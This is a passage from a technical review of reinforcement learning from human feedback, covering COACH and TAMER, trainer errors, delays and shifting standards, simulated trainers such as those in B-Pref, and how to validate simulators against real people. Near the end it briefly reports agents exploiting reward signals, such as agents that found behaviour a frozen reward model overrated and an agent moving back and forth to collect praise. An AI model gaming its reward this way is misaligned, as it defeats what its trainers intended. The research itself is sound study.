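where α is the step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the labelled action. A positive label makes the action more likely, a negative label makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The division by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the agent gets more labels on the actions it takes most often.

TAMER, by contrast, learns to predict a fixed label for each action, which can lead it to abandon a correct action when praise fades. The researchers used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many quick rewards. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for this, it moved forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large label for staying, so a single small reward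 lowered that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive label makes staying more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms in a small grid world, with 99 runs of each. When a simulated trainer gave labels equal to the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve within 100 episodes in 29 per cent of runs. When the labels depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Each algorithm did best with the kind of label it was designed for, so the comparison shows what happens when an agent has the wrong model of its trainer, but not which model fits people.

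COACH also taught the wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise over time, so the result may not hold for ordinary users.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can also settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, and so values distant rewards as highly as immediate ones. They proved that a revised version, E-COACH, converges whether the labels are rewards, verdicts of right or wrong, or advantages. The proofs assume a consistent trainer, so they don't cover one who gets tired.

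### How an agent's mistakes change the advice

An agent's performance can affect the type of advice trainers give as well as how they judge the agent. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. The arm added the right ingredient in two videos, and in the other four it failed to grasp a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions or added dishwasher pods.

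Thirty-two people chose between giving a verdict of "good" or "bad" and giving an instruction, such as "move left". Another 30 wrote comments in their own words. Everyone also marked which part of the video each piece of feedback was about.

People marked shorter parts of the video when the robot had made a mistake. Those who could choose their type of feedback mostly gave verdicts on successful attempts and instructions after mistakes, and they spent more time on the mistakes. Those who wrote comments wrote more after a mistake but took no longer overall. People gave more plain verdicts of "bad" to the mistake with the dishwasher pods than to the other mistakes. One person explained that the robot lacked a concept that a series of movements could not teach.

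Each person saw the videos in a varied order, and the robot never learned from the feedback. The study therefore shows how people respond to mistakes, but not how one person's feedback changes as an agent improves. If the same pattern holds in live training, an improving agent will receive fewer instructions and more evaluations, and each evaluation will cover a longer stretch of behaviour. A program that always applies feedback to roughly the last half-second of behaviour would then credit a whole successful attempt to its last few actions.

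### Why trainers fall silent

In all four versions of the experiment in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people labelled more and more steps early in training and then far fewer. Cobot's most devoted users also gave less feedback over time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people give less praise too, and treat this as a decline in quality. But if labels are comparisons, praise should fade as the agent improves, even if the trainer's judgement is as good as before. Tiredness could produce the same decline, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge.

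In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, people trained an agent to play Tetris. In one condition, the agent chose moves it estimated to be worse whenever its trainer's labels became less frequent, and people then gave more labels. Exhaustion therefore can't be the only reason trainers label less often, since these trainers responded when there was something to correct. It was unclear whether the extra labels improved the agent's play.

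An agent that has learned what a trainer's silence means can make serious errors if that meaning changes. In the earlier example of a trainer who mostly rewards good actions, each silence divided the odds that an action was correct by about 4.6. Suppose this trainer is now satisfied and stops labelling. If the agent takes a good action ten more times and still interprets silence in the old way, it divides the odds that the action is correct by about four million. COACH avoids this problem because silence leaves its policy unchanged.

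### Comparing scores from nearby moments

Numerical scores can drift even if the trainer keeps giving them. Ji and Chen looked for drift in the live ratings that Pref-GUIDE turns into preference labels. They found pairs of clips, at least 100 time steps apart, that showed nearly identical behaviour but had very different scores. They attribute this to people rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the goal. Random variation in the scores could also produce such pairs, so they don't establish on their own that standards rose.

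As an illustration of the problem, suppose a trainer gives these scores:

| Part of session | Exploring | Heading for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Late | −0.2 | 0.3 |

At any one time, the trainer prefers heading for the goal. But exploring early in the session scores higher than progress towards the goal later on. A reward model trained to predict the raw scores therefore has to fit contradictory data.

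Pref-GUIDE compares clips only within five-second windows. If the trainer's current standard raises or lowers every score in a window by the same amount, the comparisons don't change. Each window gives 45 pairs. The method counts two clips as equally good if their scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, and otherwise prefers the clip with the higher score.

Short windows never directly compare early behaviour with late behaviour, so the reward model has to connect the two through overlapping windows and similar clips. Short windows also don't remove mistakes that affect only one clip, such as a careless score.

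Ji and Chen compared Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE, an earlier method that fits the raw scores, in three video games. With ratings from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE outperformed GUIDE in all three games. Removing the short windows lowered its performance. With ratings from all 50 people, however, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, Find Treasure. A version that combined the outputs of all 50 people's reward models did better than either method. Local comparisons can help with drift, but unreliable scores may also need a remedy such as combining reward models.

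### Following accuracy as it changes

Mou and colleagues designed a system that adjusts to changes in an expert's accuracy. It classifies each picture itself or passes it to the expert, depending on which is more likely to be right. One version had no information about time. Another used a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one picture to the next, and took account of whether the expert's recent answers had been correct.

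The experts in the main test were simulations. Their accuracy followed the curves of the three picture labellers described above, one of whom had failed the attention checks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the system and expert together classified correctly:

| Expert's pattern | Blind to time | Using recent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.7 |
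| Temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Improvement, then a partial decline | 93.9 | 94.8 |

The researchers also replayed the three workers' real answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. With only 200 answers from each worker, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing each expert's pattern in advance. Withholding all information about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the system had learned during training when each expert tended to fail. An agent working with a new trainer lacks this knowledge. Recent outcomes mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, but they still added at most 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in accuracy.

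Labelling pictures also differs from training an agent. Every picture has a known correct answer, while an agent usually has no answer key for checking its trainer's labels. The trainer's labels also change the behaviour the trainer judges next, whereas the expert's answers don't affect which pictures come next. The study gives good reason to expect accuracy to change within a session, but it did not test whether an agent can track that change while it learns.

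### Telling higher standards from lower accuracy

Without an answer key, an agent can keep a moving estimate of C by checking how often recent labels agree with earlier ones. This estimate may fall when a trainer's standards rise, even if the trainer is just as accurate as before. Suppose 40 per cent of the moves a trainer labels are middling. The trainer approves of them early in the session, disapproves of them later, and labels all other moves the same way throughout. The trainer has made no slips, but 40 per cent of the late labels contradict the early ones, so the estimate Ĉ falls to 0.6.

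At Ĉ = 0.6, each label changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 19 at Ĉ = 0.95. The labels therefore start to have little effect on the agent just when they could teach it to replace middling moves with the best ones.

Comparing the trainer's feedback with a reference policy doesn't show whether the trainer tired or learned either, because the result depends on which moves the reference accepts. If it accepts middling moves, the trainer's measured accuracy falls from 100 to 60 per cent, which looks like fatigue. If it accepts only the best moves, accuracy rises from 60 to 100 per cent, which looks like learning.

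Standards can also change because mistakes become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe two opposite effects of rarity. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. But people sorting dots that ranged from blue to purple became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when blue dots were rare. A trainer watching a skilled agent might likewise overlook its few mistakes, or begin to find fault with acceptable moves.

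Repeated probe items can help to tell these changes apart. The experimenter records a set of moves before the session and has the trainer label the same set at the start, in the middle and at the end. The agent doesn't learn from these labels. The set should include obviously good moves, obvious mistakes and borderline moves that are acceptable but not the best. The likely patterns are:

| Change in the trainer | Obvious items | Borderline items |
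|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | More mistakes | Less consistent labels |
| Learning the task | Fewer mistakes | More consistent labels |
| Higher standards | Little change | Shift from "right" to "wrong" |
| Silence from satisfaction | Mistakes still get "wrong" | Few labels |

Small sets of probes can detect only large changes. If a trainer's accuracy on 20 obvious items falls from 95 to 75 per cent, the drop is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With 40 items, the same drop is about 2.6 standard errors. Shifts in standards may be easier to detect. If approval of 20 borderline moves falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the drop is 3.7 standard errors.

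The trainer may recognise a probe and repeat the earlier answer from memory. Mirroring the recordings, as Cederborg and colleagues did with their Pac-Man videos, makes this less likely. The experimenter can also have a second group spend the same length of time training an agent that never improves. If trainers' standards rise only in the group with the improving agent, the agent's progress is the likely cause.

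The agent should respond differently to the two kinds of change. If a trainer starts to mislabel obvious items, the agent should give later labels less weight. If only the borderline labels shift, it should give later labels full weight and stop counting earlier approvals of moves the trainer now rejects.

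## Building a simulated trainer that errs more like a person

The simplest way to make a simulated trainer more like real people is to give it their average accuracy. An experimenter can also add particular faults, such as delay, or fit all the faults at the same time to records of real sessions.

### Matching the averages

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on Mountain Car with simulated trainers based on a human trial. "Realistic" trainers matched the trial's average accuracy and frequency for each kind of advice, which were 48.47 and 26.86 per cent for evaluative advice. "Pessimistic" trainers had half the accuracy and half the frequency.

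One kind of agent used each piece of advice once. Another stored the advice and could reuse it on returning to the same state. The probability of reuse started at 80 per cent and fell by 5 per cent each episode. The researchers ran each combination 100 times:

| Simulated trainer | Agent that used advice once | Agent that stored advice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative, realistic | Reached the goal but did not find the best policy | Learned faster than an agent without a trainer |
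| Evaluative, pessimistic | Failed | Failed |
| Informative, realistic | Learned faster than an agent without a trainer | Learned almost immediately |
| Informative, pessimistic | Did better than the agent that stored advice | Repeated bad advice too often |

Surprisingly, the realistic evaluative trainer helped at least one agent even though more than half its labels were wrong. If the program flipped verdicts at random, each label carried about 0.002 units of evidence by the measure used earlier for Advise, compared with 0.83 at C = 0.8. The researchers attribute the result to the way the agent gradually stopped using stored advice. That explains why bad labels did no lasting harm, but not why the agent did better than one without a trainer.

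How the program made its mistakes may explain the result. The paper describes an error as replacing the recommended action with one that isn't optimal. Suppose the evaluative trainer did this first and then praised the agent only for matching the resulting recommendation. With three actions, it would praise the best one 48 per cent of the time and each of the others about 26 per cent of the time, so the best action would still be the most likely to earn praise. If the agent chose at random, 66 per cent of the labels would be correct. The same accuracy setting can therefore produce a useless trainer or a fairly good one, so experimenters should publish the rates of praise for good and bad actions as well as the setting.

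Matching the averages also didn't limit the advice to an amount that a person could give. The realistic evaluative trainer kept giving advice at the same rate for the whole run, and gave an average of 486,503 labels to the agent that used each piece of advice only once.

Random errors also remove information that late labels still contain. Suppose that people in the human trial judged 95 per cent of actions correctly but usually pressed the button one action late, and that this caused the low accuracy of their evaluative advice, as Bignold and colleagues suspected. An agent that matched each label to the right action would get 2.65 units of evidence from it, but rematching would not help with labels from a fixed-rate trainer that was 48.47 per cent accurate. An experimenter who used this trainer to test a method for handling late labels would wrongly conclude that the method was useless.

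### Adding separate faults

*B-Pref*, the set of tests by Lee and colleagues, includes five flawed trainers that compare pairs of clips. All five start from a perfect trainer, which prefers the clip with the higher total reward. The stochastic trainer instead prefers clip 1 with probability

P(clip 1) = exp(β S₁) / [exp(β S₁) + exp(β S₂)],

where S₁ and S₂ are the two totals and β sets how reliably the trainer picks the better clip. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the trainer becomes perfect. *B-Pref* uses β = 1. The trainer then picks the worse clip 27 per cent of the time if the totals differ by 1, but less than 1 per cent of the time if they differ by 5. Its errors therefore fall mostly on close pairs, as people's do. However, the error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but make the trainer much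 more accurate.

The other four trainers each have a different fault:

- The myopic trainer gives more weight to the end of a clip. It multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t), with γ = 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get 65 per cent of the total weight and the first 25 get 7 per cent.
- The mistake trainer flips 10 per cent of its labels at random.
- The skip trainer discards a pair if neither clip's total reaches a threshold.
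- The equal trainer calls two clips equally good if their totals differ by less than a threshold.

The thresholds for skipping and for calling a tie rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the reward the current agent earns in an average clip. If the agent earns 600 in a 1,000-step episode, it earns an average of 30 per 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 3.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and the older PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each combination. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skip and equal trainers, but often poorly with the mistake and stochastic trainers. Treating every label as only 95 per cent certain made little difference to PEBBLE's performance with the mistake trainer.

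On the four-legged walker, the skip and equal trainers were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect trainer must choose a winner even when the difference is trivial, which probably teaches the reward model distinctions that don't matter. Human trainers' reluctance to choose may therefore be an advantage, and a simulation that forces a choice on every pair would miss it.

An experimenter who sets the mistake rate from data on human disagreement can easily set it too high. Rajaram and colleagues cite a figure of about 25 per cent for how often human labellers disagree. Two people who each make independent errors on 15 per cent of pairs will disagree on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 25 per cent, of them. People who tend to make the same mistakes will disagree less often at the same error rate, so the error rate can't be worked out from the disagreement rate alone.

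Lee and colleagues tested each fault separately. Kim and colleagues drew one of the five faults at random for each label, so their simulated user may give too much weight to the end of one clip but not the next. A person with that habit may well keep it all session. The 30 simulated users do have lasting differences, because each gives its own weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency.

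### Five faults in a taxi game

Huang and colleagues tested their five measures of a trainer in a grid game where a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. The agent combined Q-learning with TAMER. The researchers started with a perfect trainer, changed one measure at a time, and ran each setting five times for 2,000 episodes.

The agent learned more slowly when labels were rarer, later or less accurate. The trainer's strictness also had a large effect. The perfect trainer praised only the best action. As the trainer accepted more lower-ranked actions, the agent did worse, until it couldn't learn the task.

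Bias made surprisingly little difference. Only a trainer that never criticised anything clearly impaired the agent's learning. The effect of bias varied more during the first 250 episodes, however, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the small game and long training gave the agent time to recover. A person is unlikely to label 2,000 episodes, so the early differences may matter more in practice.

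The result also depends on the definition of bias. The positively biased trainer skipped some criticism but never praised a bad action, so every label it gave was correct. Real trainers, like the people who taught Sophie to bake a cake, may also give praise as encouragement or as a hint. In the taxi experiment, the lenient trainer praised inferior actions, and this did serious harm. The result with the positively biased trainer therefore shows that an agent can cope with missing criticism, but not that undeserved praise is harmless.

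Huang and colleagues also defined bias differently when they measured it in people, by comparing the share of actions a person praised with the share that were best. In the simulation, bias controls how often the trainer withholds criticism, so an experimenter can't simply use a person's measured score as the setting.

### Fitting the faults together

One fault can change the effect of another. Suppose a trainer praises 95 per cent of good actions and 60 per cent of bad ones. As calculated earlier, a "wrong" then divides the odds that an action is good by 8. Now suppose half the labels arrive one action late, and each action is equally likely to be good or bad. A good action then gets "right" 86 per cent of the time and a bad one 69 per cent of the time, so a "wrong" divides the odds by only 2.3. Testing bias and delay separately would not show how much less informative criticism becomes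 when they occur together.

Faults can also depend on the situation. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* included trainers that knew only part of the Mountain Car valley. When the trainer advised only near the bottom, the agent learned a worse policy than it would have alone. The researchers thought the agent had followed the advice for too long. In a driving task, another trainer made mistakes because it followed a sensible rule that ignored part of the goal. It always recommended steering away from an obstacle on one side, even where staying close would have allowed more speed.

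The following program, an illustration, combines faults of this kind. For each simulated session it copies the habits of one real person, estimated from that person's log:

```
At the start of a session:
    person = one fitted person, chosen at random
    belief = empty table

After the agent takes action a in state s at time t:
    g = the group of similar states that contains s
    if belief has no entry for g:
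        belief[g] = "mistaken" with probability person.m[g],
                    otherwise "correct"
    if belief[g] is "correct":
        approved = the actions that the reference policy accepts in s
    else:
        approved = the actions that people wrongly favour in s

    with probability 1 - person.L(a in approved, agent's recent success):
        stay silent and stop here

    if random() < person.tired(t):
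        praise = person.habit        # presses without looking
    else if a is in approved:
        praise = person.p
    else:
        praise = person.q

    label = "right" with probability praise, otherwise "wrong"
    delay = a random draw from person.delays, in seconds
    put label in a queue, due at time t + delay

At every moment:
    send the agent each label that is due
```

Because of the table of beliefs, a trainer that has misunderstood a group of states gives the same kind of wrong answer there for the rest of the session. The trainer praises actions it believes are good with probability p and actions it believes are bad with probability q. The probability that it gives any label, L, can fall as the agent improves, just as Cobot's users gave less feedback once they were satisfied. A tired trainer presses out of habit without looking at the action.

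The program measures delay in seconds because the same reaction time covers more actions when the agent moves faster. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly converts time into simulation steps, dividing the response time by the real duration of one step and rounding up. There, however, the delay is that of an AI assistant advising a simulated person who is cooking, tidying up or using a phone. The simulated people differ in skill and trust, and they make mistakes scheduled by the researchers, such as skipping a step when the task reaches a certain point. The paper's human study compared the benchmark's quality scores with people's preferences and did not test whether the mistakes resemble those of real people.

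An average can hide all the structure in such a trainer. As an illustration, suppose there are two actions in each state, one good and one bad, and the agent chooses between them at random. The trainer has p = 0.95 and q = 0.30, and gives labels equally often for both actions. The table adds the other faults in turn:

| Faults included | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| Separate rates of praise | 82.5% |
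| Also misunderstands a tenth of the states | 76.0% |
| Also presses without looking a fifth of the time | 70.8% |
| Also gives half its labels one action late | 60.4% |

A fixed-rate trainer with C = 0.604 would match the last figure. But an agent that corrected the timing would have a trainer who was right 70.8 per cent of the time, and it could do better still by learning which states the trainer misunderstood. Neither improvement is possible with the fixed-rate trainer.

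To fit the program, the experimenter should estimate the timing first, because every other estimate depends on matching labels to the right actions. Repeated labels in similar states can then separate lasting misunderstandings from slips, and probe items spread through the session can measure tiredness. After that, p, q and L can mostly be estimated by counting. The program groups similar states because one session won't contain enough labels to estimate a separate value for each.

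The program copies all of one person's habits at once because the habits may be correlated. Suppose half the people in a study are slow and careful and the other half are fast and careless. A program that drew speed and accuracy separately would make half its trainers either fast and careful or slow and careless, although no such people took part.

### Checking the simulator on new people

A simulated trainer with this many adjustable parameters can reproduce the sessions used to fit it and still fail to describe anyone else. The experimenter should therefore fit it to data from some people and test it only on data from other people. If one person's labels appear in both sets, the program can pass the test by reproducing habits it copied from that person during fitting.

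In 2021, Bignold and colleagues proposed three principles for simulated users. Consistency means that the simulated user should do nothing the intended user wouldn't do, and completeness means that it should be able to do everything the intended user might. Variation means that simulated users should resemble real ones without always behaving like the average, so they should sometimes do unusual things. A fixed-rate trainer does badly on all three because it is as likely to mark an obvious success as a failure as it is a borderline one, its feedback is never late, and every copy has the same tendencies.

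For a fair comparison, the simulated trainers and the held-out people should judge the same recorded actions. The experimenter can then compare several patterns.

Suppose 20 per cent of labels are wrong. If the errors are random, only 4 per cent of runs of consecutive errors last three labels or more. If a wrong label is followed by another 60 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of runs last that long, even with the same overall error rate. Long runs can come from tiredness or from misunderstanding a situation, so the experimenter should check where runs occur as well as how long they last.

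A simulated trainer's error rates should vary from state to state as much as people's do, and should be highest in the same states. If a trainer gives five labels per state and makes errors at random 20 per cent of the time, the error rates of different states have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If the trainer is always wrong in a fifth of the states and always right in the rest, the standard deviation is 40 points.

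The experimenter should compare the full distribution of delays for simulated and real trainers, not just the averages, because a few very slow responses can cause much of the harm. The experimenter should also check that shifting the labels back in time improves accuracy by the same amount for both.

**Differences between people.** If the simulated trainers vary as much as real people do, about half the held-out people should fall within the middle half of the simulated trainers on each measure. With ten held-out people, there would then be only about a 1 per cent chance that one or none fell in that range. Such a result would be good evidence that the simulation is wrong, but ten people are too few to detect small faults.

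The experimenter should also train agents on both sets of labels and compare how they learn. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, did this for the perfect trainer that most researchers use. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a two-legged robot, and the majority decided the label. The agents received their last labels at step 190,000 and then trained until step 500,000. A score of 1 means that an agent did as well as one trained on the task's own reward:

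| Task | People, to step 190,000 | Perfect trainer, to step 190,000 | People, afterwards | Perfect trainer, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

If the experiment had stopped when the labels ended, the perfect trainer would have seemed an excellent substitute for people. Metcalf and colleagues think people gave less useful guidance once the robot's behaviour was close to the goal. They used majority votes, which cancel many individual slips, so the gap between the perfect trainer and a single person could be larger.

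The same study found that labels can differ a lot without changing what an agent learns. In the first round for the running task, people and the perfect trainer agreed on only 58 per cent of pairs, but the agents trained on their labels scored 1.01 and 0.96 respectively. After that round, people's labels led to better agents than the perfect trainer's in all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people calling some pairs equal, which fits the equal trainer's success in *B-Pref*.

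Different faults can also produce similar learning curves. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human labels for Atari games were often about as useful as 40 per cent fewer labels from a perfect trainer. The paper suggests three possible reasons: people made mistakes, different people labelled inconsistently, or they worked at an uneven pace, so that too many labels covered similar situations. An experimenter could reproduce the learning curve by removing 40 per cent of a perfect trainer's labels, but an agent designed to detect mistakes would then have none to find. A simulated trainer should therefore match both the human labels and the learning curves they produce.

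The checks may miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this with simulated users that ask AI agents to build things such as web apps and games. The researchers gave these simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Sets of checks from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten, and some overall scores rose when the simulated users accepted broken work.

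Zhou and colleagues' own checks detected all ten faults. These checks compare the simulation with real users at three levels: how it ranks different agents, how users behave as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals and character of the person it represents. Zhou and colleagues tested six simulators, and none was best at all three. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately did not behave the most like real users.

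An experimenter can test the checks on a simulated trainer in the same way. One useful test is to shuffle the trainer's errors among all the labelled actions. The overall accuracy stays the same, but the errors no longer cluster in particular states or late in the session. If the shuffled version scores as well as the original, the checks don't distinguish a realistic trainer from a fixed-rate one.

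## Testing whether a result carries over to people

Even a simulated trainer that passes every check on its realism may lack some human habit that affects how the agent learns, so an experimenter has to test a result with people to find out whether it holds for them. The right test depends on what the result is supposed to show.

### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use simulated trainers to support four kinds of claim, and human errors threaten each in different ways:

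| Claim | Human errors most likely to overturn it |
|---|---|
| Advice helps the agent at all | Undeserved praise that the agent can collect repeatedly, mistakes at a decisive point in the task, late labels |
| Method A beats method B | Any pattern that one method handles better, such as clusters, delay or changing standards |
| A method tolerates errors up to some rate | Clusters and drift, because the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm |
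| A given Ĉ is the right weight | All of the above, and positive bias, which makes C depend on how well the agent is doing |

The most robust claim is that advice helps. In a master's thesis that tested several methods with both simulated and real trainers, Kircher found that human input nearly always sped up learning. Advice can still fail, as with the agent on the five squares that moves back and forth to collect praise and never finishes the game.

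Rankings of methods are more fragile, since they can depend on how the simulated trainer errs. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) compared two ways of discounting advice. The paper's own method sets the level of trust separately for each state, partly by checking whether the trainer's advice there is consistent. The rival method relies more on the agent's own policy as time passes. A simulated trainer gave bad advice on one square of a small grid. When the bad advice varied, the paper's method learned significantly faster. When the trainer repeated the same bad advice, the method had no discernible advantage, because repeated bad advice passes the consistency check.

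Li and colleagues compared RIME, which filters suspect preference labels, with three methods that do not. When the errors depended on the clips, RIME came first in 6 per cent of cases in HalfCheetah, 37 per cent in Walker and 44 per cent in Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each come first 25 per cent of the time, so the filter seems to have helped in Walker and Quadruped and hurt in HalfCheetah.

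The error rate a method tolerates means little unless the kind of error is also specified, as RIME's results in HalfCheetah showed. The best value of Ĉ is even harder to carry over to people, because it depends on how much errors cancel out as well as on C.

### From recorded labels to live sessions

A test with people can proceed in five steps:

1. Record people labelling an agent's behaviour, with the time of every button press.
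2. Train each method on each person's labels, many times over.
3. Train each method on a matched-noise control for each person, in which correct labels are flipped at random at that person's error rate.
4. Compare the methods' learning curves, first with the people's labels and then with the controls.
5. Have people train the most promising methods live.

The control keeps everything about a person's labels except which ones are wrong. The person in the earlier table of 100 moves labeled 70 and got 14 wrong. The experimenter corrects those 14, then flips 14 of the 70 labels at random and leaves the other 30 moves unlabeled. A single random draw might leave the labels in an important state correct, so it is best to repeat this with 20 or more draws.

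This control would put about nine of the 14 mistakes on downward moves and five on upward moves, whereas the person made three on downward moves and 11 on upward moves. A second control can keep the person's number of mistakes for each kind of move and randomise only which labels are wrong. If an agent does worse with the person's labels than with the simple control, but does equally well with the person's labels and the second control, the person's lean towards praise explains the gap. If the gap remains with the second control, the experimenter should look for clusters, drift or delay.

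A faulty reference policy can also create a gap. If the reference marks good moves as wrong, as the Pac-Man oracle did, the control's "correct" labels will mark them as wrong too. The agent may then learn more from the person than from the control for reasons unrelated to the pattern of errors.

The learning curves should continue after the last label, because a gap between human and simulated trainers may appear only then, as it did in the study by Metcalf and colleagues. To test a value of Ĉ, the experimenter can train agents at several values on each person's labels, choose the value that works best for half the people, and check it on the other half.

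Training on recorded labels, called replay, gives every method the same labels from the same person for the same situations, and the experimenter can repeat it without tiring anyone. But an agent that learns from a recording may reach situations that nobody labelled, and a method that chooses its own questions can't get answers to questions the person never saw. When two methods are compared, recordings made only with agents trained by one method will cover the situations it reaches better than those the other reaches. The recordings should therefore include behaviour from both methods at several stages of learning.

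Labels collected only at the start of training can harm an agent's learning even when they contain no errors. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes agents trained only on such early labels, which a program had given without errors. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on and on.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new agents. In three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. The new agents had found behaviour that the frozen model scored too highly, and that a labeller would have seen and marked down during ordinary training.

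Replay also leaves out how trainers react to the agent, such as by raising their standards, going silent or getting frustrated. Testing whether one method brings out better teaching than another therefore requires live sessions. Each person should train one agent with each method, half starting with one method and half with the other, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either.

### Two methods that swap places

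As an illustration, suppose each state offers one good action and one bad one, and a trainer gives five labels in every state. Method A follows the majority of the labels. Method B does the same in half the states. In the other half it has had enough experience to use its own estimates, which are right 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each method picks the good action when the trainer is right 80 per cent of the time:

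| Trainer's errors | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.2% | 92.1% |
| Always wrong in a fifth of the states | 80.0% | 85.0% |

When errors are random, the majority label is more reliable than the agent's own estimates, so B loses two points by ignoring it. When errors are clustered, the majority label is less reliable than those estimates, and B gains five points.

Real people would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose eight people take part, all of them right 80 per cent of the time. The experimenter trains each method 50 times on each person's labels and 50 times on that person's controls. The table gives B's average score minus A's, in percentage points:

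| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's labels | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Matched-noise control | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2.0 |

The analysis should treat each person as a single observation. For the people's labels, the eight differences have a standard deviation of 2.27, so the standard error of their mean is 2.27 / √8 = 0.80. With eight people, a 95 per cent range extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.6 to 4.4. The range for the controls is −2.6 to −1.4. B is therefore better with people's labels, and A is better with random errors.

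The most direct test of whether the pattern of errors matters is to subtract each person's control from that person's result. The differences are 7, 8, 6, 4, 5, 3, 3 and 0. Their mean is 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 6.6.

All 50 pairs of runs on one person's labels share the same mistakes, so the 400 pairs are not independent. If the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs of runs on the same person's labels, treating all 400 as independent would give a standard error of about 0.3, which is far too small. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same people's labels would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.80 to 0.74, whereas adding eight more people would reduce it to about 0.57.

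Live sessions need many more people than replay. Each person can train each method only once or twice, so luck in a single run does not average out. With the variation assumed here and one live run per method, an experimenter would need about 50 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 points. Replay with 50 runs per method would need fewer than ten people. It therefore makes sense to use replay to narrow the choice of methods before running live sessions.

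### Studies with both kinds of trainer

Few researchers have compared the same methods with simulated and human trainers. The clearest example is Krening and Feigh's *Newtonian Action Advice* (2019), in which an agent follows spoken directions. When the trainer says "right", the agent moves right for a set number of steps, then goes back to choosing its own actions. It follows the advice again whenever it returns to the same place, unless the trainer has given new advice there.

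One experiment compared Newtonian Action Advice with Policy Shaping in a game where the agent must rescue an injured person and avoid a radiation leak. An error-free oracle had the right direction for every square. For Policy Shaping, the program used each direction to judge the agent's move as good or bad. The agent using Newtonian Action Advice learned faster with advice on 20 per cent of steps than the Policy Shaping agent did with judgements on 98 per cent.

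Twenty-four people then trained both agents by voice, half starting with each. The methods ranked the same as before. Newtonian Action Advice earned a higher average reward (p < 0.001), took less time to train and needed fewer steps to finish the game. People also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005). Krening and Feigh's tests paired each person's two results, so the person was the unit of analysis.

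The experiment compared two complete systems, so it can't show which part made the difference. A choice among four directions can carry twice as much information as a verdict. Software trained on film reviews also had to classify the human trainers' verdicts as positive or negative, while the directions needed only four words. Because the oracle made no mistakes, the study didn't test how well either method handles errors.

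Results from the oracle could have misled the researchers about how long the agent should follow each direction. When the agent followed each one for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but learned a worse policy. It kept walking into walls, and the oracle, which gave advice at random moments, took many episodes to correct it. But with the same five-step setting and two well-timed directions, "down" and then "right", the agent finished in ten steps every time. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would quickly stop an agent from walking into a wall. That is very plausible, though their human experiment didn't compare the two settings.

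*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used one method throughout, so it can't show whether a ranking of methods holds with people. On eight simulated robot tasks, it compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a perfect trainer. Human labels ranged from half as useful as perfect ones to equally useful, depending on the task. But with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than perfect ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

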